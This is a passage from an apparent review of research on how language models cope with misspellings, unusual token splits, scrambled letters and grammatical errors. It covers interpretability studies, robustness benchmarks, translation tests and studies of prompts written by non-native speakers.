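| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | 3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6 | 2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | 35.8 | 69.9% |

All three networks rebuilt at least half of the words. But a network's highest recovery score doesn't predict its accuracy well, since Llama recovered more words than Qwen and lost far more points. The timing of recovery seems to matter more. Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter early on and most of the rest in a jump much later. Qwen's low score remains odd because it still answered nearly as well as before. It recovered 86% of two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five or more letters, so perhaps it stores long words in a form that this matching method misses.

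A word that researchers can read off a vector may play no part in the answer, so Yang and colleagues also removed the words. For a token $t$ with vector $w_t$, they changed the vector $h$ at each of the token's letters to

$$h - \langle h, w_t\rangle\, w_t.$$

If $w_t$ has length 1, this deletes the part of $h$ that points towards the word and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards, and hardly at all when they started late. In Llama, most of the drop came from deleting the quarter of the words that the model recovered early. Starting earlier also means deleting in more layers, which must account for some of the difference.

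Yang and colleagues then blocked attention among the letters of the same token. Blocking it in only the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models. In one example, they split "What is the capital of France?" into letters and blocked attention only among the six letters of *France*. The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still predicted cities, but it had mostly lost the information that the country was France.

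These experiments explain how a network recognises correctly spelled words that are split into unusual pieces. They also worked with words cut at random into larger pieces, but none of them involved a wrong letter.

### What instruction tuning adds

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on 20 question sets in *Broken Tokens?*. None of their three models had trained on varied splits such as StochasTok's. On average, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal score when the questions were split at random and 90.8% when they were split into characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B, an open research model, kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

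These percentages overstate how much performance the weaker models retain, because models can score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. OLMo 2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% on ARC-Easy when it received the text as individual characters. It therefore kept 43% of its score by this measure, although guessing alone would give about 25% accuracy.

All three models had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example instructions paired with good responses. When Zheng and colleagues gave character-split questions to base models, which have had only the initial training on general text, the output was barely readable. When a user who liked to host guests asked for a recipe, the base model replied that it was glad "that you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome". The reply is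 relevant, so the model had picked up the content of the question. Supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement in spelling, grammar and overall quality, and the stages after it added less.

To find out which part of that training mattered, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama base model in several ways and measured the share of words in its answers that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words. The share was 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.07 when they ran instructions and responses together with no marker between them, and 0.18 when they kept the markers but replaced the examples with single passages cut in two. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked about as well as the usual markers. The model apparently needs to learn that a response is a separate text and need not continue in the style of the prompt.

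When asked to repeat a single word split into unusual pieces, the base Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. When given a misspelled word and a correct word split into unusual pieces, they identified the misspelled one 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models recognise the word but treat the unusual split as a spelling mistake, which the base model then imitates. It is less certain that the models treat the split as a mistake, since a model may also score at chance because it is bad at this kind of comparison.

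The finding concerns correct spelling and freely written answers, so it is weaker evidence about users who make real typos and want an answer chosen from fixed options.

### Words that are really misspelled

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* tests the same words with a typo and with only their tokenisation changed. A model reads a definition such as "a young swan" and has to name the word, *cygnet*. For each model, the researchers chose the definitions that it answered correctly with the most confidence, 5,000 in most cases, so accuracy on clean text was 100%. They inserted a random letter or digit into the words that mattered most for the answer, turning *young* into *youneg* (*you* + *neg*). In a control version, *young* was spelled correctly but split into *y* + *oung*.

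They then looked for neurons, single values inside the feed-forward networks, that responded to the typo and not merely to the split. If $s_n$ is the average activation of neuron $n$ on a set of inputs, its score is

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}}, s_n^{\text{split}}\right).$$

They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons" and measured accuracy with these neurons switched off, and again with an equal number of random neurons switched off:

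| Gemma 2 model | Clean: intact | Clean: random off | Clean: typo neurons off | One typo: intact | One typo: random off | One typo: typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 9B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 27B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Switching off the typo neurons hurts performance on clean text at least as much as on text with typos. The smallest model lost 16 points on clean definitions and 13 on those with a typo. These neurons are therefore probably part of the general machinery for reading words and sentences, and there is little sign of a separate spelling corrector. Each experiment was run only once, and the 9B model gained three points when random neurons were switched off, which gives an idea of the chance variation.

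Every model had typo neurons in its middle layers. Gemma had many more in its early layers, while Llama and Qwen had more in their late layers. Word recovery also happened early in Gemma and largely late in Llama, so in both studies the depth of this processing differed between model families.

To match *doct* + *ro* with *doctor*, a network needs information about how its tokens are spelled, and its vocabulary vectors hold only part of that. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained small classifiers to predict a token's letters from its vocabulary vector. For three of their four models, accuracy was above 80% for the first letter and fell steadily for later ones. Yet Llama 3 8B could spell out 94% of its tokens. When the classifiers used vectors from inside the network instead, their accuracy jumped partway through the layers, about 45% of the way up in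 Llama. The task was spelling words out, so the layers involved may differ when a model processes a typo. Still, the results help explain why a small spelling change is harder for a network to handle than an unusual split that preserves every letter.

### Scrambled letters

Assembling a word's letters is not enough to identify it if another word has the same letters. For example, *form* and *from* are indistinguishable when their inner letters can be in any order. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted how often this happens in the British National Corpus. They sorted each word's inner letters alphabetically, leaving the first and last letters in place. Only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words (0.12%) became identical to another word, compared with 13,904 (1.27%) when they sorted all the letters.

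Those shares are of the vocabulary, and many of the affected words are common. Multiplying the number of affected words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences when only the inner letters are sorted and 36 million when all the letters are, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. Ambiguity is therefore rare in a word list but affects about one word in 40 of running text in the first case and more than one in three in the second.

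When a scrambled word could be more than one real word, context usually shows which is meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word in an otherwise unscrambled sentence and had BERT use the context to choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time for inner-letter scrambling and 97.0% for full scrambling. Some pairs were much harder. When the hidden word was *spectre* and the alternative was *sceptre*, BERT was right only 39% of the time. The overall accuracies are upper estimates for sentences in which the neighbouring words are scrambled too.

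Small BERT models trained from scratch on normal Wikipedia text averaged 0.712 across eight English language tasks, compared with 0.675 when the inner letters of each word were sorted and 0.694 when all its letters were sorted. Four times as much training raised the inner-letter model to 0.709, though the normal model did not get the extra training. Both models trained on sorted text were worse than the normal one throughout at judging whether sentences are grammatical.

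Sorting always gives the same result for the same word, so *people* always becomes *pelope*, which the new tokeniser stored as a single token. This mostly renames the model's tokens. The experiment shows that letter order carries little information, but it does not show how well a model trained on normal text would read a scrambled word.

### Grammatical errors inside a translation encoder

Every token in *two car* is familiar, so the model has no word to recover. Issam and colleagues examined how the encoders of OPUS-MT, M2M100, mBART and NLLB process such errors, using sentences that each had one wrong article, preposition or noun number. These are the same kinds of error as in their fine-tuning.

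The researchers first trained a simple classifier on each layer's vectors to detect the wrong word. Its F1 score generally rose through the first half of the encoder and then levelled off. Wrong articles were easy to detect from the first layer. Errors in English noun number were almost undetectable in that layer, and the best F1 for them in any layer was only 0.48, compared with 0.84 in French. French articles and adjectives also mark number, so a noun with the wrong number disagrees with the words around it.

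Next, they compared the vectors of the wrong words with those of the correct forms in the same sentences. The vectors generally grew more alike from layer to layer, but those for prepositions moved apart again in the deeper layers. Some of this convergence would happen without any correction, because the two words share a context and each layer mixes more of that context into their vectors. The fine-tuned systems provide better evidence of correction. After training on errors, the distance between the two vectors in the last layers was close to zero in most cases, and the classifier became worse at finding the error there, as if the encoder had removed it.

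To find what caused this, Issam and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time (each layer has several working in parallel) and measured whether the wrong word ended up further from its correct form. The heads that mattered drew on grammatically relevant words. For a wrong article in English, these were mainly nouns and adjectives, and for a wrong noun number, adjectives and articles. Fine-tuning only slightly changed which words these heads drew on, but the deeper layers relied on these heads more.

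All of this concerns correctly spelled words in translation encoders, where each word's vector can draw on the words on both sides of it. In most language models, it can draw only on the text before it, so the model cannot handle an error that only a later word reveals until it reaches that word. Issam and colleagues expect similar behaviour in the early layers of such models but have not tested it.

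### Model size against tokeniser

If networks repair damaged words internally, larger networks should do it better. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested the Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 families in *Tokenization Falling Short* and conclude that adding parameters reduces the problems tokenisation causes, though typos still do harm. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from their TokSuite models, that tokeniser design matters more than model size, training time or data.

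The groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Chai and colleagues' evidence on model size includes puzzles such as unscrambling a word or naming the theorem behind a formula. With one solved example in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 named 45% of theorems and the 70-billion-parameter version named 79%. But larger models score higher on most tasks, so a higher score on a puzzle doesn't show that awkward tokens harm them less. Showing that requires comparing results on the same question with and without the damage, as TokSuite does.

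Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same data with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that each model lost. The last column gives the range across their 14 tokenisers at one billion parameters.

| Change to the text | 300 million | 1 billion | 7 billion | 14 tokenisers at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04–0.18 |
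| Noise, English | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Noise, other languages | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.18–0.25 |
| Word forms, English | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Optional accents, other languages | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.33–0.55 |
| Decorative characters, English | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.11–0.61 |
| Average of all categories | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.17–0.27 |

The average barely changes with model size because it includes accents, decorative characters and word forms, where size makes no difference. For noise in other languages, the largest model lost just over half as much as the smallest, and less than any of the 14 one-billion-parameter models, whichever tokeniser they used. Altıntaş and colleagues name noise as the exception, and it is the most relevant result for typos.

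The English results are less reliable. Altıntaş and colleagues report an English noise drop of 0.15 for the 1-billion-parameter model in one comparison and 0.09 for the same model in another, and two copies trained from different random starting points scored 0.09 and 0.14. The 7-billion-parameter model's 0.09 is therefore not clearly better. Results for English spelling and grammar errors vary even more. The drop for these errors went from 0.14 to 0.00 when they retrained the smaller model with Gemma 2's tokeniser on slightly less text. In other languages, the noise drop across the three starting points was 0.24 to 0.29, so the larger model's 0.14 is a real improvement.

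### Training data, instruction tuning and the choice of test

The three sizes all trained on about 100 billion tokens, which isolates the number of parameters but is little text by current standards. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion. Published models that use the same tokenisers as TokSuite's lose less on noisy English:

| Tokeniser | Noise drop, TokSuite training (repeated runs) | Noise drop, published model |
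|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.02 (2 billion parameters) |
| Qwen 3 | 0.12–0.16 | 0.06 (1.7 billion) |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.08 (1 billion) |

The two models in the Llama pair are the same size, and the gain between them is slight. The other two published models are somewhat larger than their counterparts, and the companies haven't fully disclosed how their data and methods differ. Still, a model can lose most of its sensitivity to English typos without a change of tokeniser, probably in part because more web text contains more misspellings. Similarly, in Pagnoni and colleagues' comparison of two Llama-style models, 16 times as much training text brought a subword model close to a byte model.

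Size also helps among the published models, up to about 4 billion parameters. The noise drop in English was 0.12 for Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.06 with 1.7 billion and 0.01 with 4 billion. For larger models it stayed between −0.03 and 0.04. TokSuite's questions are so easy that noise barely lowers even a mid-sized model's accuracy, and harder questions might still separate the larger models.

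Instruction tuning doesn't explain the disagreement. Altıntaş and colleagues tested four pairs of published base and instruction-tuned models, and the tuned version lost 0.01 to 0.02 more on English noise. Zhao and colleagues also saw no gain in robustness to typos from instruction tuning. This is compatible with the large effect in *Broken Tokens?* because TokSuite compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so a base model that would have written "haviin gauests" can still give the right answer the highest probability.

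Model size matters most when words are spelled correctly but split in an unusual way. Yang and colleagues found that splitting ARC-Easy into letters lowered Qwen2.5's score by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Gemma 2's score fell by 33.7 points at 2 billion and 3.5 at 9 billion. Size does not guarantee robustness across model families, since Mistral 7B lost 58.4 points and ended at 25.1%, about chance.

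The advantage of size is smaller with real misspellings. One typo in a definition lowered Gemma 2's score by 14 points at 2 billion parameters, 7 at 9 billion and 5 at 27 billion. These figures may still overstate the advantage, because each model was tested on the 5,000 definitions it answered most confidently. A larger model is likely to be more confident about its 5,000, so a typo is less likely to change its answer.

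Chai and colleagues are therefore right about typos, at least for small and mid-sized models, and larger models are usually also trained on more text. Altıntaş and colleagues are right about text with unusual characters. Models that use the Llama 3.2 tokeniser lose 57% to 60% of their accuracy on decorative letters, whatever their size. A tokeniser that first converts these letters to plain ones, as XGLM's does, helps.

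## What current models do with users' errors

Much of what researchers know about how networks repair damaged words comes from small open models that they can inspect and retrain. Most people use larger systems, where the effect of a mistake depends on where it is in the prompt. A typo in a sentence that the user wants translated changes the source text, while a typo in the instruction may make the model less likely to do what the user wanted.

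### Errors in the text to translate

Translation systems have become much better at reading typos. The four systems that Peters and Martins compared are almost equally good on clean English–French text, but their COMET-slopes for swapped letters range from 71 points lost for OPUS to 4 for GPT-3.5. The three larger systems date from 2022 to early 2024, and the developers of the open ones used no technique aimed at robustness. Other typos give a similar picture, again with one error in every word:

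| COMET points lost | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French, letter dropped | 64 | 22 | 19 | 7 |
| English to French, letter doubled | 47 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| English to French, neighbouring key | 73 | 25 | 27 | 8 |
| Korean to English, two letters swapped | 50 | 23 | 26 | 21 |

Doubled letters barely affect the larger systems, perhaps because all the correct letters are still there in the right order. GPT-3.5's large lead disappears when the source is Korean. Swapped letters lower its score by 21 points in that case, compared with 4 to 7 points for the other source languages.

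Tower's losses also depended on the direction of translation. Swaps lowered its score by 19 points from English to French and by 28 from French to English, while NLLB lost 21 or 22 either way. Tower is built on Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English, so its training data probably contained far more English typos than French ones.

Neither model size nor the number of languages can fully explain the gap between OPUS and the rest. The OPUS models have at most 235 million parameters and NLLB has 3.3 billion, but when Peters and Martins added a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, it resisted swaps about as well as the larger one. M2M100, which is also multilingual and has 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS. NLLB and M2M100 were trained on different data, which may explain the difference between them, but nobody has isolated the cause.

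The stronger systems' errors are also harder to notice. As Peters and Martins swapped letters in more French words, the translations by NLLB and GPT-3.5 became less accurate but remained fluent English, so a reader who doesn't know French would have no hint that anything was wrong.

Real errors in social media posts give the same ranking. From German to English, the estimated loss of quality compared with the cleaned-up posts ran from 4.0 points for OPUS down to 1.3 for GPT-3.5. Peters and Martins found these losses in the other three directions:

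| Estimated quality lost | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| English to Spanish | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Spanish to English | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The improvement therefore holds for text that people wrote themselves, but it is smaller than the synthetic test suggests. OPUS lost three to six times as much as GPT-3.5 on these posts, compared with 16 times on swapped letters in English–French. If swapped letters were as common as the words that annotators rewrote in the English posts (6.9%), GPT-3.5 would lose about 0.3 points from English to German, but it lost 1.2 on the posts. The two figures come from different versions of COMET, but the gap is plausible because many of the rewritten words are abbreviations, which a model has to know rather than work out from the letters.

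Newer systems have had less testing of this kind, apart from Wali and Nisioi's experiment with Hausa, where errors still did GPT-5.1 considerable harm.

### Misspelled questions

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of how the newest models handle misspelled input. The closest is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models, including a version of Gemini 4, easy questions in groups of four close variants, for example with different names or reordered clauses. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got only 86% of the groups right when they had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. This is only indirect evidence about typos, because sixteen answers allow more chances for error than one, and most of the mistakes across all the models involved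 reading images.

The most recent model in a published typo experiment with detailed scores is GPT-5.4. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered one character in 10% of the words of each question. They ran the model with its internal reasoning switched off and with reasoning set to high:

| GPT-5.4, accuracy (%) | Clean | Wrong key | Letters swapped | Clean, reasoning | Wrong key, reasoning | Letters swapped, reasoning |
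|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions on a passage | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| Everyday physical tasks | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| Likely continuation of a text | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| School mathematics | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model more fragile because it carries early misreadings through more steps. Their evidence is weak. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, and without reasoning the model scored three points higher on one task after the letters were swapped. With wrong keys, about 60% of the gap between reasoning and no reasoning comes from the text-continuation task.

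Unlike MulTypo, the program can also alter numbers in the mathematics questions, so a swap may turn 16 into 61 and change the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues looked at questions that four open models had answered correctly before the swaps. The models then got 77% wrong when a swap hit a number and 33% wrong otherwise. Typos in ordinary words therefore do harm these smaller models, but part of the loss in mathematics comes from changes to the questions rather than from a failure to read typos.

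The location of typos matters as much as their number. In mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added, typos in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 points, while typos in an irrelevant sentence of equal length lowered it by 2.5. Fillers such as "um" and "you know", which are common in dictated text, had almost no effect.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six sets of multiple-choice questions after changing the words in several ways, including typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. The most harmful change lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters lost 7.1 to 9.4 points, so Romanou and colleagues reject the idea that scale alone solves the problem.

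These are worst cases, however, because they take the largest of several drops on each question set. Typos alone lowered Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by roughly 2%. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure may not apply to the model in normal use. When Romanou and colleagues had Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from three kinds of change to the words shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite effect on smaller question sets, though with a different model and a different kind of reasoning.

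Losses were also small in a French test that left the numbers in the questions unchanged. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced common typing errors into French questions. They dropped apostrophes (*jai* for *j'ai*), removed accents (*ecole* for *école*) or simulated hits on neighbouring keys. The accent and keyboard errors altered about 10% of the words, and the apostrophe errors 5%. Across seven tasks, six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points. The larger models in both families lost less.

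Keyboard typos did the most damage, and the overall figure averages all three kinds of change. If the other two had done no harm, typos alone would have lowered the scores of Qwen3 8B, the worst-affected model, by about 5.4 points and those of Qwen3 32B by about 2. Zhu and colleagues found average losses of 11 to 15 points from wrong keys in open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models and tasks differ, but the gap probably also reflects the care taken to preserve meaning. Yu and colleagues did not alter numbers or words that the answer depended on, and Romanou and colleagues had judges confirm that nearly all their altered questions kept the information needed to answer them.

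Other recent results are harder to interpret. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of the words had a typo, and to 68.8% when 75% did. Oddly, the score fell more between no typos and 5% than between 5% and 75%, so something else may have differed between the clean and the altered runs. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness among small open models, and on one difficult question set two small Gemma models scored higher with typos than without.

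*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in the letters that make up a Korean syllable still lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. These errors did more harm than missing spaces. As with GPT-3.5's Korean translations, results for English typos do not reliably predict how models handle errors in other scripts.

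### Errors in the instruction

People who ask a chatbot for a translation often paste in clean text and type the request themselves. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, added errors to the request but left the source text and language names unchanged. They applied seven error profiles to four prompts that teams had used in a translation competition, and tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Tower, on Czech–Ukrainian, English–German and English–Chinese.

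For each profile, they computed the correlation between the translation score and the altered prompt's similarity to the original. A value near 1 means that quality fell steadily as the prompt became less similar to the original, and a value near 0 means there was no such pattern.

| Error profile | What the prompt looks like | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | "Reaajaky fgo trormm" (an extreme case) | 0.77 |
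| Spelling by ear | "Tranzlate thees from" | 0.75 |
| Lazy user | informal wording plus misspellings | 0.65 |
| Typical misspellings | "Tranzlate dhiss from" | 0.49 |
| L2 writer | simplified phrases plus misspellings | 0.44 |
| Informal wording | "change lang" | 0.44 |
| Simplified phrases | "You translate this text to" | 0.18 |

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that spelling matters more than phrasing. The table supports this only partly, because a correlation measures how regularly quality falls, not how far. A profile that lowers the score by only half a point overall could still reach 0.77 if the score fell steadily. The spelling profiles also had ten levels of severity and the phrase profiles only two, which makes a steady trend easier to detect in the spelling profiles.

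The better-supported finding is that the choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic errors. A good prompt with a few mistakes often did better than a poor prompt with none. The two shorter prompts were the most resilient overall. Typical misspellings had no consistent effect on one of them (a correlation of −0.01), and simplified phrasing improved results with the other. No prompt was best for every model. A prompt with headings marked by hash signs worked well with GPT-4o mini, but the other models tended to copy parts of it into their answers.

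*Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) found a similar effect with correctly spelled prompts. Of three prompt wordings, the one that added "only output the target text" gave the highest share of answers with no commentary and no text in the wrong language.

Users' errors lowered the automatic translation scores mostly by making the models add text around the translation. When Schmidtová and colleagues read the worst-scoring outputs, the translations themselves had usually changed little, but the models had added "here is your translation", repeated the source sentence or explained their choice of words. A person can skip these extras, but they are a real problem for a program that passes the output straight on to a customer. GPT-4o mini added less text than the other models, so its lower scores more often meant a worse translation.

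Badly damaged prompts also led models to answer in the wrong language more often. COMET can still give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian, so its scores probably understate this failure.

Some models could translate even when most letters in the prompt were scrambled and it was illegible, often by inferring the task from the two language names and the source sentence. Llama once treated the scrambled request as a cipher and "decoded" it as "Fantastical life line gone". The experiment left the language names intact, but a real user who misspells *translate* may also misspell *Ukrainian*, so the task was easier to infer than it would be in practice. The errors were also artificial, generated by programs and language models.

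### Errors in a request for writing

A user who asks for an email or a summary in imperfect English wants the result in good English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether 34 open-weight models provide it. They had a language model translate real Chinese chatbot requests into English of varying quality. The instructions set a level from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions from a scale for grading learners' essays, namely content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitals). At the lowest level, one request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

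Misspellings and grammatical mistakes in users' requests had little relation to those in the models' responses, but the quality of the response did depend on the request. A second language model rated each response from 1 to 5, and a one-level improvement in a dimension of the request went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues compare this with model size, where a tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 0.21 points. By that measure, a one-level improvement corresponds to using a model 1.6 to 4.6 times larger.

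Content and mechanics had the largest effects. This fits poorly with the study's conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities, because mechanics consists of surface features such as spelling. Models can answer a badly spelled request without spelling mistakes and still give a less useful answer. Grammar and mechanics had weak effects in translation requests.

Part of the effect of content is unrelated to language. The instructions for the lowest content level specified ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", and a vague request gets a worse answer whoever writes it. The rating model also had a fluent translation of the full request, so it could mark a response down for omitting details that the poorer version had lost. Human raters gave 100 of the poorer translations and their peers an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning,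 which suggests that such losses occurred but were limited.

To hold meaning more nearly constant, Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar content and different fluency. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better responses, organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with worse responses. It seems unlikely that correct grammar harms an answer. The result may instead arise because the five ratings tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. Zhou and colleagues had left organisation out of their main analysis for this reason, but they included it in the paired analysis. The paired analysis also used only three models, so its negative result for grammar is weak evidence about how models treat grammatical errors.

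The ratings are only moderately reliable. On 100 responses, the rating model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two people's scores. The grades from the model that graded the requests correlated at 0.47 with the known proficiency of 656 learners' texts. Noise in the grades for requests would usually make the effects look smaller than they are, and when dimensions are related, it can also cause one dimension's effect to be attributed to another. A larger concern is that a language model told to write poor English may not make the mistakes that Chinese speakers make.

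### Prompts that non-native speakers wrote

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, avoided that doubt by collecting about 12,500 prompts from 124 people. Each writer received a task and, where relevant, the answer a model should give, and wrote a prompt to match. The table shows accuracy in percent for native and non-native writers. For the last column, the researchers also told the model to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker, whichever the writer was.

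| Model | Tasks with one right answer: native, non-native | Rating of a food review: native, non-native | One right answer, model told: native, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82, 81 | 76, 80 | 84, 81 |
| GPT-4o | 94, 93 | 77, 84 | 94, 93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87, 86 | 75, 80 | 87, 84 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87, 87 | 77, 79 | 88, 63 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 83, 82 | 75, 79 | 83, 82 |

On tasks with one right answer, non-native writers lost at most about one point. On food reviews they did better than native speakers with every model. The models often judged native speakers' reviews to be more positive than the writers intended, which may reflect cultural habits more than English skills. In writing tasks such as paraphrasing, non-native writers again tended to score slightly higher, partly because their paraphrases stayed closer to the original sentences.

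The largest gap in the table came from describing the user as a non-native English speaker, not from the user's own English. When the researchers told Claude 3 Sonnet that it was answering a non-native speaker, it replied to several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, and its accuracy fell to 63%. The same thing happened when they wrongly described native speakers as non-native.

These models are now more than two years old, and most of the writers rated their own English at the two highest levels of the European scale. Lee and colleagues found losses of up to 46% for learner English, but a language model generated that text and it included beginners' errors, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Part of the difference comes from proficiency and part from the artificial text, and separating the two would require prompts written by beginners.
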